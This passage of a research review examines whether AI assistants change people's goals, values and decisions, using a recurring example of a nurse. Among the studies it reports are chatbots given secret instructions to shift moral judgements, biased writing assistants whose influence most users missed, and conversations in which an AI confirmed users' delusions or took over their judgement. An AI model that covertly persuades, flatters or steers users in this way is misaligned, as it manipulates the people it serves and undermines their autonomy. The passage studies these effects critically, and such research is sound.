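Two weeks is also a short time for a career goal. The average progress rating was below the middle of the scale in every group, and one of the three questions asked whether participants felt they had already achieved their goal. The nurse could not become a ward manager that quickly, but she could easily send an email about it and feel on track.

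### Did the coach change what people aimed for?

The researchers asked everyone for career goals, but 40.3% of the goals in the coach group were about something else, most often fitness and health or personal finance, compared with 13.2% or less in each of the other groups. The researchers had not set out to test this difference, but it is the experiment's most relevant result for goal ownership. Because they assigned people to groups at random, it is fairly good evidence that the conversation changed which goals people set, although the dropouts and missing goals weaken it somewhat.

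Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné think the coach uncovered priorities that people found more meaningful. They had instructed it to follow users' priorities and not to force goals on them. In the coach group, people with at least one goal outside work averaged 2.39 on self-concordance, compared with 1.37 for those with only career goals. This seems to support their view, but the gap was about the same size in the questionnaire group, and in the group with no support, people with only career goals scored higher.

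Another possibility is that a friendly conversation about what energizes people tends to lead them to goals outside work, such as running. The researchers did not record participants' goals before the session, so they cannot tell whether the coach drew out an existing wish or created a new one. People with goals outside work reported about as much progress as the rest of the coach group, but that does not show which of the two happened.

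### Writing goals and coaching people to set them

Chi and colleagues compared goals written by a model with goals people wrote themselves, so the AI made a decision for one group that the other group made for itself. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné compared people who all chose their own goals but had different amounts of help. The theory of psychological ownership predicts a large loss of ownership in the first study and a smaller one, or none, in the second, because people who talk to a coach still make choices and put thought into them.

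This prediction is untested because the second experiment did not measure psychological ownership. Chi and colleagues did not measure self-concordance. A person might feel less ownership of a coached goal than of one she wrote alone, even if her reasons for pursuing it are just as good. The outcomes also differ, since a person can take one step towards a goal without feeling on track to achieve it.

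An earlier experiment suggests that help with a goal people have chosen themselves can also reduce motivation. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) asked 543 British adults to choose a goal and refine it with one of five chatbots. The simplest chatbot explained what makes a good goal and accepted whatever people typed. The most elaborate guided them step by step, offered suggestions and asked for improvements. People who used the most elaborate chatbot produced much more specific goals than those who used the simplest (3.62 against 2.15 on a scale from 0 to 4), but they had a weaker intention to act on their plans (5.22 against 5.87).

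The researchers suggest that people may have felt the elaborate chatbot was taking over, or may have realized how much work their goal would involve once they had to specify dates and actions. If the second explanation is right, the weaker intention could be an improvement. If the nurse loses interest in management after the chatbot makes her write down what a manager does on a Tuesday, she has learned something about whether the goal suits her.

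### Accountability to a machine

People can feel answerable to a chatbot even if they know it is a program. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné cite earlier research in which people applied social norms to machines that communicated in ordinary language. The chatbot had a name, Leon, and it asked follow-up questions and arranged to check in later. Participants may also have felt accountable to the researchers behind it, who were due to contact them two weeks later.

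In self-determination theory, expecting somebody to ask about a goal would count as an external reason for working on it. If coaching worked mainly through this pressure, we might expect self-concordance to fall, but on average it did not. After two weeks, people who felt more accountable had slightly less self-concordant reasons, but the correlation (−0.15) is too weak to support much of a conclusion.

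People also use accountability to pursue goals they fully endorse. Someone who wants to get fit may arrange to meet a friend at the gym because she knows she would otherwise stay home. If the nurse has long wanted to take the wound-care course and asks an assistant to check on her every Friday, the pressure serves her own goal, and she can end the check-ins. In the experiment, a third of the people with no support later asked for reminders or check-ins.

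But a Friday check-in would work just as well for a goal that the assistant had talked her into. If she reports good progress towards becoming a manager, she may only be trying not to disappoint the coach. Progress is therefore poor evidence of ownership, and researchers who use it as their main outcome should also ask whether people would continue if nobody checked.

People who received goals from a model often dropped them, which gave them some protection against goals that did not suit them. An assistant that both suggests goals and follows up on them could weaken that protection, though neither experiment tested this. Leon's effect on accountability mostly faded within two weeks, but a commercial assistant might prolong it by sending a reminder every morning.

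## Does talking with an AI change what people value and do?

The nurse could come away from a conversation with a new goal even if the assistant never suggested one. She wants to advance in her career and spend time with her patients, and her values help her choose when she can't do both. If a conversation made achievement matter more to her, she might start to prefer management to the wound-care course.

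### Schwartz's circle of values

Shalom Schwartz's current theory distinguishes 19 values and arranges them in a circle. Values that sit next to each other express compatible motives, so people tend to hold them together. Values on opposite sides pull in different directions. The 19 values form four larger groups:

| Group | What it covers | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty, pleasure | Personal |
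| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Social |
| Self-transcendence | The welfare of other people and of the wider world | Social |

Psychologists often measure these values with the PVQ-RR, the revised version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. It contains 57 short portraits of people, three for each value, and respondents rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

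The raw ratings are hard to compare because some people give high ratings to everything. Someone who rates every portrait 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every portrait 3, since neither puts one value above another. Schwartz therefore recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their scores to find their value priorities.

Centred scores like these can mislead because the score for one value can change when only the importance of another has changed. Suppose the nurse scores 3 for self-enhancement, 4 for openness to change, 4 for conservation and 5 for self-transcendence. Her average is 4, so her centred score for self-transcendence is +1. After a conversation, her self-enhancement score rises to 5 and her other scores stay the same. Her average is now 4.5, so her centred score for self-transcendence falls to +0.5, although she cares about other people as much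 as before.

### Ten minutes with a neutral assistant

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether talking with an AI can change people's value priorities when the AI isn't trying to persuade them. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three dilemmas from Reddit posts, each of which set personal interests against obligations to others. One poster was considering a better-paid job in another city, but had a partner who liked where they lived. Another had a sports scholarship and wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on him for half the rent and for the care of a younger sibling.

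After each piece of advice, participants rated 19 of the 57 portraits, one per value, so nobody saw the same portrait twice. In a separate test with 100 people, scores from these short forms correlated at 0.88 or more with scores from the full questionnaire.

Participants encountered AI only with the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action, advocate values or settle the dilemma. The fourth group, an active control, read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations from the post, and could not reply to it.

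The main outcome was a personal-focus score, which weights each centred group score by its number of portraits:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

All four groups began slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than in the control group, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini. Dividing these differences by the starting standard deviation (0.84) gives effect sizes of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. All three were statistically significant, and the models did not differ reliably from one another.

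Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement, as participants gave more weight to achievement and power. Centred scores for self-transcendence fell, but the raw ratings barely changed, as in the nurse's example, so there is little sign that participants cared less about others.

Participants' opinions of the AI did not predict whose priorities shifted. They rated it on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trust, which together explained 7.5% of the variation, a result that was not statistically significant. A modest link is still possible in a sample this size, but users' impressions would not have given an evaluator a good way to identify the people whose priorities had shifted.

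### How far did the shift fade?

By the third questionnaire, which followed a new dilemma without any AI, the differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08, and none was significant. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the shift was temporary.

The control group's personal focus also rose. The published figures imply a rise of about 0.11 points between the first and second questionnaires. It rose by another 0.11 between the second and third, while the conversation groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points. About a third of the fading of the effect therefore came from the control group's rise. All four groups finished somewhat further towards personal focus than they had started. The control group rose just as much when nobody used an AI, so the repeated dilemmas and questionnaires are a more likely cause of its rise than the text it read.

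It is also unclear why the conversation groups' priorities shifted back. The last part of the session took only about six minutes, and participants spent it on someone else's problem. The initial change may have faded with time, or it may have been specific to the dilemma they had just discussed. If the nurse spends a month thinking about the same decision and keeps discussing it with the assistant, her priorities might not shift back so quickly.

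The experiment doesn't show how these people would have compared with people who used no AI, since the control group also read AI-written text. It also doesn't establish that the exchange itself caused the shift. The conversation groups spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma, and their models could raise considerations that the fixed text left out. The extra time spent thinking about someone's career prospects might by itself lead people to rate achievement more highly.

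Rahman and colleagues suspect that the direction of the shift reflects the values the models express. Earlier audits found that commercial models tend to express values typical of Western, educated and rich populations, who put more weight on autonomy and achievement. This would explain why models from three companies shifted people's ratings in the same direction, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers also did not score which side participants' advice favoured, so the change in ratings is not evidence that anyone told the poster to take the job.

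### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Other researchers have told the AI which side to argue. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler and a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to discuss the act and try to change the rating, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

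The table shows average ratings for people who also answered a follow-up 14 to 16 days later.

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot shifted people's ratings in both directions, and the shifts were still present two weeks later. The paper describes the effect as growing stronger, but the ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation.

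Regression to the mean makes the persistence of the effect less certain than it looks. Someone who gives an extreme rating once will tend to give a more moderate one the next time, since chance plays some part in any extreme answer. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so this drift would look just like persuasion.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral-chat acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below. Neither set changed reliably over the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, acts with high ratings in the neutral condition drifted down. The researchers point out that ratings in the persuasion condition held steady during this period, but some of the total change since the first rating might have happened without any persuasion. To find out how much, they would need to compare the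 total change in both conditions for acts that started equally high, but they analysed the two periods separately. Their overall index of persuasion does not solve this, because it counts every move towards the middle as a success for the persuasive chatbot, while moves up and down cancel out in the control condition.

A second experiment had a similar result. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to a model that favoured either deontological reasoning, which stresses duties and rules, or utilitarian reasoning, which stresses consequences, and they shifted towards the reasoning their model favoured. Two weeks later, the shift towards deontological reasoning had partly faded, while the shift towards utilitarian reasoning had not declined significantly. The paper interprets this persistence as a sign that participants had internalized the arguments, but a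 person can keep a new opinion for two weeks without being able to explain it.

Both experiments measured moral judgements, which are narrower than values. A participant who becomes more forgiving of the manager who promoted his relative may still care about fairness as much as before, and have changed her mind only about what fairness requires in this case. Teng and colleagues also asked a closely related question, how much punishment each person deserved, and participants who came to see an act as less immoral did not consistently want a lighter punishment.

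Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the influence. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The concern about unnoticed influence predates today's chatbots. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early large language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side.

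People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good for society. In a survey after the task, 45% of them agreed that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (*d* = 0.22). The assistant that criticized social media shifted survey answers by a similar amount in the other direction (*d* = 0.19). Even when the assistant contradicted people's own views, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

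Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task, because asking beforehand might have committed people to the opinions they stated. These recollections also differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation, which the researchers attribute to the assistant. If the same happens with goals, asking the nurse afterwards what she used to want would understate how much she had changed.

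Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) repeated the finding in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardized testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. According to Rahman and colleagues, warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect, and an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text. The second result gives some support to the idea that interaction also mattered in Rahman and colleagues' own experiment. But in all this work on writing, the researchers chose which side the assistant took, and the attitudes concerned public issues that most people never have to act on.

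### Acting on an AI's advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied whether people follow an AI's advice about their own lives (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Most talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly assigned control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice.

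Of those who had discussed a personal problem with the model, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. The rate was slightly higher when the model had information about the person, such as demographics and answers to earlier questions (77.7%, compared with 73.6% without it). People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice, although few conversations involved very high stakes.

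The rate was 64.8% for career advice, 70.5% for relationships and 73.0% for health. All three topic rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the researchers probably calculated them from a different set of participants. The overall rate is best read as roughly seven in ten or more.

A high rate of following advice does not mean that the AI changed what people did. In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed the model's advice, because it offered suggestions there too. The rate was 16 points higher among people who discussed a problem, perhaps because they had something to solve. No group thought about its problems without an AI, so the trial cannot show how many people would have done the same things anyway. If the nurse already plans to ask her supervisor about the wound-care course and the assistant tells her to do so, she will truthfully report that she followed its advice.

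One result suggests that people weren't only following advice to do things they already planned. They were more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which they presumably hadn't been planning to do. But this is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was. They also relied on people's own reports, and some participants may have claimed to have followed advice because they thought the researchers wanted that answer.

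### Did the advice do people any good?

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health, sleep and social life into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower (by 0.09) than those who had discussed hobbies. The hobby chat may have cheered people up, or spending 20 minutes on one's problems may be unpleasant.

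Two to three weeks later, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 below the hobby group to 0.04 above it. The trial therefore found no lasting benefit or harm from discussing a personal problem instead of a hobby. Averages can hide harm to a few individuals, so the researchers also counted the people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had worsened past a clinical threshold. The share was about 6 to 8% in every group.

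People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. The difference was at least as large in the hobby group, yet it seems unlikely that tips about hobbies helped people more than advice about their health or marriage. People who followed the advice may simply have been more willing to make changes, or more eager to report good news.

The lack of benefit in the trial doesn't show that the advice suited people badly. Self-determination theory predicts that people gain more from attaining goals that suit them, but few people attain an important goal within three weeks, and many participants may have followed advice as modest as going to bed earlier.

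### From a change of emphasis to a change of goals

A goal includes a commitment, so a change in how important something seems to a person is not enough to show that her goals have changed. Researchers would also need to know what she was committed to before the conversation and find her committed to something else afterwards. They would need to measure again after a delay to check that the new commitment lasted, and it should affect what she does when she has other options.

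None of these studies meets that standard. Rahman and colleagues measured value priorities before and after the conversation, but within a single session and without asking about participants' goals. Teng and colleagues waited two weeks, but they measured opinions about other people's behaviour. Luettgau and colleagues came closest to real life because their participants acted on the advice, but they did not record participants' goals before or after the conversation, and most advice can serve a goal that someone already has. The AI career coach experiment is still the best evidence that a conversation can redirect people's goals, but it also lacked a record of their earlier goals.

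However, a brief change of emphasis can still have lasting effects if a person makes a decision during it. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which the values active at the moment of choice best predicted what people chose. Suppose that talking to the assistant makes achievement seem unusually important to the nurse for half an hour, and she applies for the manager's job in that time. By evening, her priorities are back to what they were that morning. A questionnaire the next day would show no change in her values, but in three weeks she would have an interview for a job she chose while her priorities were different.

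## What can conversation records show about who set the goals?

The experiments described so far mostly compared people's answers before and after they used an AI. A transcript records what happened in between. It can show whether the nurse or the assistant first mentioned management, even if she later remembers the assistant's idea as her own. Researchers can also use AI models to label far more conversations than people could.

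### Tracing a goal through a conversation

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a system that uses language models to estimate how much a person and an AI each contributed to the goals of a conversation. It defines a goal as a desired outcome, such as a one-day Manhattan itinerary, together with the requirements it must meet. Each requirement must be specific enough for a reader to check with a yes or no, for example that the itinerary includes a rest stop after lunch.

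A language model first splits each message into single actions, such as asking or suggesting, and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither. It then lists the requirements and records who created, revised or deleted them. Next, it looks for actions that influenced each requirement. An action has direct influence if it states or changes the requirement. It has indirect influence if it only prompts the other party to do so, as when an assistant offers several options and the user picks one. Indirect influence earns 1 to 3 points and direct influence 4 or 5, with the full 5 for first stating a requirement. Finally, CoTrace adds up the points:

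a speaker's contribution to a requirement = sum of the points for that speaker's goal-shaping actions

Suppose the nurse's conversation has five messages. She asks for a study timetable that fits the wound-care course around her shifts. The assistant drafts one and mentions that someone with her experience could also become a ward manager. She replies that she had never thought of that and asks for a plan for applying by September. The assistant tells her she must first take a leadership course and speak to her supervisor by June. She agrees and adds that Wednesday evenings must stay free.

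CoTrace would probably find two desired outcomes here, a study timetable and a plan for becoming a manager. The table gives plausible points for the second outcome, assuming each message contains at most one relevant action per requirement.

| Requirement | First stated by | Nurse's points | Assistant's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for a manager's job by September | Nurse | 5 | 3 |
| Take a leadership course | Assistant | 2 | 5 |
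| Speak to her supervisor by June | Assistant | 2 | 5 |
| Keep Wednesday evenings free | Nurse | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 13 |

The nurse gets 5 of the 8 points for the decision to apply, although she had never considered management until the assistant mentioned it. This is because CoTrace does not count advice as a requirement until someone adopts it. The rule is reasonable for dividing credit for a plan, since she could have ignored the suggestion. But researchers who want to know where her goal came from would have to look at the indirect links, because the totals don't show it.

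The totals also depend on how the assistant makes its case. If it had given three separate arguments for management and each had earned 3 points, it would have 9 points to her 5 for the same decision. A subtler remark might earn nothing, because CoTrace only judges the influence of earlier messages that are similar enough in meaning to the message that states the requirement. If the assistant had opened by praising how well she trains junior staff, the praise might be excluded even if it started her thinking about management.

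### People set the direction and models fill in the details

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations with chatbots from five companies. The chatbots contributed 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of task, and they rarely shaped the overall objective. Their share of the specific requirements was larger, at 33% in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

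These figures suggest that people usually decide what they want and leave many of the details to the model. But the figures are a poor guide to conversations about what to do with your life. Only 76 of the conversations concerned planning, and most of the others were about writing or programming. CoTrace also defines a goal by what the conversation is supposed to produce. In the nurse's case that is a plan, and her ambition to become a manager appears only as the plan's purpose.

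People who don't know what they want may leave more of the decisions to the assistant. In a simulation where AI models played both parts, Kim and colleagues told the simulated user to give only vague hints about its preferences, and the share of requirements that came from the assistant rose from 31% to 70%. A real person might react differently to an assistant that took over, but someone who asks for help with "the coming year" leaves the assistant many decisions to make.

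The researchers also showed ten people an analysis of their own travel-planning conversations. Nine said it made them notice something new about how they had worked with the AI, and several were surprised by how many small decisions the AI had made. On a scale from 1 to 5, they lowered their ratings of how much of the work they had done themselves by an average of 1.8 points. But their average rating of how much they had shaped the goals rose by 0.2, and their average rating of how much the AI had shaped them fell by 0.4. Individual ratings moved a lot, but the group did not conclude that the AI had set their goals without their noticing.

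One participant objected that the tool had missed the mental work of choosing between the AI's suggestions. This is a serious gap for a study of goal ownership, because a person may come to endorse a goal through that kind of thinking even if the transcript contains only the word "yes".

### How accurate is the scoring?

One of the researchers checked more than 160 items from each of three stages of the analysis and judged 92% to 97% of them correct. The check covered only what CoTrace had extracted, so it does not measure how many goals or influences the system missed. In six of the nine mistakes about influence, the AI judge credited the wrong speaker. In some of these, the user had stated a broad goal and the model had worked out the concrete requirements, but the judge gave the user the main credit.

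Results can also vary widely between judges. The default judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, attributed 37% of requirements to the assistant, whereas a much smaller Llama model attributed 77%. Larger models agreed more closely with GPT-5.2, so the small model was probably less reliable. Kim and colleagues added random errors to the judge's output and found that their main conclusions usually held, even with 30% of the labels corrupted. This test is less reassuring about a judge that consistently favours attributing requirements to the user, because its errors would all push the result in the same direction.

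### Conversations that could lead people astray

CoTrace divides credit for a goal but does not measure whether the AI's contribution served the person. In a study led by Anthropic researchers, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for distortion. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes what patients understand about their own health. This gives every doctor the potential to mislead, but whether a patient comes to harm depends on how the doctor uses it. The researchers rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe:

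| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI lets a minor error pass | The AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks its opinion on values | The user regularly relies on it to say what is right | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
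| Actions | The user asks for input but stays in charge | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

On this scale, the nurse's conversation would probably count as mild. The ratings for value judgements and actions depend mainly on how much the user hands over, and she never asked the assistant what she should want. These ratings are therefore poorly suited to detecting an assistant that volunteers a new goal. If the assistant had described the job without mentioning budgets and rotas, it might have given her biased information, but the judge would have to notice the omission to detect this.

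Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. An average over all uses of an AI is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in conversations where people are most likely to discuss their goals.

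Users usually invited the AI's influence. In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, they almost always asked for its verdict and rarely disputed it. When the risk was to users' actions, the AI most often wrote a complete script, such as a message to a partner, which the user appeared to send unchanged.

### Rare events and imperfect judges

Sharma and colleagues tested their AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales, three for distortion and four for risk factors such as the user's vulnerability. The judge matched the person's rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, a judge that rated every conversation mild would be within one level of every rating except severe. A one-level difference can also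 decide whether a conversation counts towards the published rates.

Errors matter more when the thing being counted is rare. About 1,140 conversations, or 0.076%, were rated as having severe potential to distort beliefs. Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 110,000 conversations, after a cheaper model removed those with little relevance. If it wrongly rated 1% of these as severe, that would be about 1,100 false alarms, nearly as many as the total. A test on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate of 1%. The summaries of severe cases describe people who came to believe in elaborate conspiracies with the AI's encouragement, so the cases are unlikely to be mostly false alarms. But the true rate could easily be well above or below the published one, and the researchers warn against reading their results as precise.

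They also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they seemed to have taken an action that did not reflect their values, often sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. The researchers found no cases of users acting on a distorted value judgement. These figures probably miss many cases, because someone who regrets following an AI's advice has little reason to go back and say so. The nurse might realize that she misses her patients only in her second year as a manager, long after the conversation ended.

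### Approval now, regret later?

Users rated conversations with the potential for distortion above average. They gave below-average ratings to conversations where they seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgement or plan, partly because regret was one of the signs of such action. The study compared different conversations and did not follow anyone from approval to regret, so it can't show that people enjoy such conversations at first and regret them once they act. This may well happen, because an assistant that takes the user's side or supplies a finished message is pleasant to use, and any harm comes later. The result for value judgements is especially uncertain because the researchers had no confirmed examples on which to test the relevant classifier.

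If users approve of distorting answers, training on their approval could make the problem worse. Developers often use a *preference model*, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to draw an assistant into taking over the user's judgement. Picking the answers that the model scored highest neither reduced nor substantially increased the share that took over the user's judgement. This suggests that ordinary preference training doesn't remove the behaviour or strongly encourage it.

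The researchers also found that moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the increase continued over several months, and the researchers could not identify the cause. They studied only conversations that users had chosen to rate. As models improved, users may have had fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so personal conversations would make up more of the sample. A shift towards riskier topics cannot explain the whole trend, because the rates also rose within those topics.

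*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) starts instead from harm, examining the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. For some of them, journalists had confirmed that the events described in the transcripts happened. This is much better evidence of harm than a rating of the potential for harm, but it doesn't show how often such harm occurs, because the researchers sought out people who had been harmed.

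### Asking an AI what to aim for

Some people ask an AI directly what their goals should be. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, distinguish questions that ask an AI to supply a personal judgement from questions that ask for help in reaching one. They call the first kind treating the AI as an oracle, and divide personal questions into four types:

| Type of question | Treats the AI as an oracle | Keeps the judgement with the user |
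|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Why do I procrastinate? | What are common reasons for procrastinating? |
| Judging right and wrong | Was my manager unfair? | What would make such criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing what to do | What should my fitness goals be? | How could I work out my fitness goals? |
| Expressing oneself | Write a text to my friend | Make my draft shorter |

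The researchers used an AI judge to sort about 69,000 messages from two public collections. In both, people treated the AI as an oracle in more than 90% of their questions about understanding people or judging right and wrong. When they asked what to do, they asked the AI to choose about 45% of the time and asked for options or approaches slightly more often.

They also recruited 52 American adults who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and who donated 140,834 messages, some from as early as December 2022. When these people asked a personal question, the odds that they treated the AI as an oracle rose by about 40% a year. This held when the researchers compared each person only with themselves, so the arrival of new users does not explain it. But oracle questions did not increase significantly as a share of everything people typed, partly because people asked the AI to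 write personal messages for them less often. Their overall share also did not change in the larger public collection, which covers 2023 and 2024.

Before seeing their results, only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role in which they used AI most. Afterwards, 35 expressed surprise and 19 said they wanted to rely on AI less in this way. One "felt a little gross" about asking the AI what to do more often than asking for help in working things out. The wording of the results may have contributed to this reaction, because the researchers gave participants an unflattering description of oracle use, "Tell me what to think or do". When asked how their use compared with what they wanted, 25 said it was about right and 23 said it was too much.

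The AI judge was about as consistent as the two people who checked it. Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With nine categories, including one for messages that were not personal questions, a random guess would match a checker's label about 11% of the time. The judge agreed with one of the checkers 72% of the time, and correcting for chance gives (0.72 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11), or about 0.69. The exact calculation gives at least 0.67 for the judge's agreement with each checker, the same as the agreement between the two checkers. The labels are good enough for broad comparisons, though more than a quarter of individual labels are open to dispute.

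How people ask also depends on the AI. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked to a randomly assigned chatbot that was flattering, contrarian or balanced. About 5.5% of messages to the flattering and contrarian chatbots treated the AI as an oracle, compared with 4.4% of messages to the balanced one. A rise in such messages over the years could therefore partly reflect changes in the models.

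This method would also give the wrong result for the nurse's conversation. It might count her request for a study timetable as treating the AI as an oracle, because she asked it to make a plan for her. It would miss the suggestion that changed her goal, because it scores only what users write. Cheng and colleagues did not record what people did with the answers, so someone who asks what her goals should be and ignores the reply looks the same as someone who follows it.

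### Testing the assistant instead

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test how AI models respond to 3,000 invented messages, with no real users involved. There are 500 messages for each of six behaviours that they consider supportive of human agency, and two of these are especially relevant to goals. In one set of messages, a user asks the model to make an important life decision and says that they will act on its answer, and a good response leaves the decision to the user. In the other, a user must choose between an odd but harmless value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and something like money. A good response respects the value and doesn't steer the user towards the alternative.

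For each behaviour, an AI judge starts from 10 points and deducts some for specific faults. The main results cover 25 models released up to August 2025, but the researchers later tested nine newer ones on 600 of the messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.3%, compared with 44.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Companies have since released newer models, including the Claude Opus 5 that Cheng and colleagues used in August 2026, so these scores are not a current ranking.

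An overall score can also hide a low score on the behaviour that matters most here, respecting unusual values. In the main results, Anthropic's models supported agency best on average but scored lowest on this behaviour, at 25.1%. The average includes behaviours, such as correcting false facts, that have little to do with who chooses a person's goals.

Instructions from the company that runs the chatbot can change the results too. Models scored 6.5 to 21.1 percentage points higher when Sturgeon and colleagues told them to support the user's autonomy than when they were told to be direct and efficient. The gap was largest for leaving important decisions to the user, averaging 30 points. The nurse could therefore get very different treatment from two products built on the same model.

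The AI judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with people. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, pairs of AI judges scored 0.72 to 0.80. The main judge scored 0.58 against the average rating from a group of people, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others, so the judge was closer to the typical human view than most individuals were. But people disagreed so much about which answers support agency that the AI judges' consistency may only mean they apply the same debatable definition.

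Each test also covers only one message and one reply. A model could decline to choose the nurse's career in its first answer and still persuade her to go into management over the next hour. It could also recommend management outright, and she might ignore the advice.

### Goals that never reach the transcript

The nurse's conversation starts with the wound-care course, so a reader would assume that this was her goal and that management was new to her. In the five-message version, she says so. Without that remark, a reader could not tell whether she had wanted to be a manager for years or whether another assistant had suggested it the week before. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they would have missed the answer even if it appeared in another of her conversations with Claude. CoTrace excludes unstated goals by design.

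Researchers could fill some of these gaps by asking the people who donate their conversations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that participants label a sample of their own messages with what they intended and what resulted. Participants could also list their goals when they join a study and donate only the conversations that follow, so that researchers wouldn't have to rely on their memory of past goals.

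Studies on the scale of Anthropic's are harder to combine with questionnaires. Anthropic says outside researchers have had to choose between AI companies' published analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, and public collections of conversations that may not reflect typical use. The company has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude conversations, using a tool that protects users' privacy. But the tool reports patterns across many conversations, so it is of little use for finding out what one nurse wanted beforehand.

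Even a complete record of a nurse's goals and conversations would not show what she would have done without the AI. Some experienced nurses become interested in management after a bad winter or a colleague's retirement, and some of them happen to be talking to an AI assistant at the time. Their transcripts would look much like those of nurses whom the assistant had persuaded. To tell how many goals the AI had changed, researchers would need to know how often similar nurses change their goals without AI assistance, preferably from a comparison group chosen at random.

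## How can an experiment isolate an AI's effect on goals?

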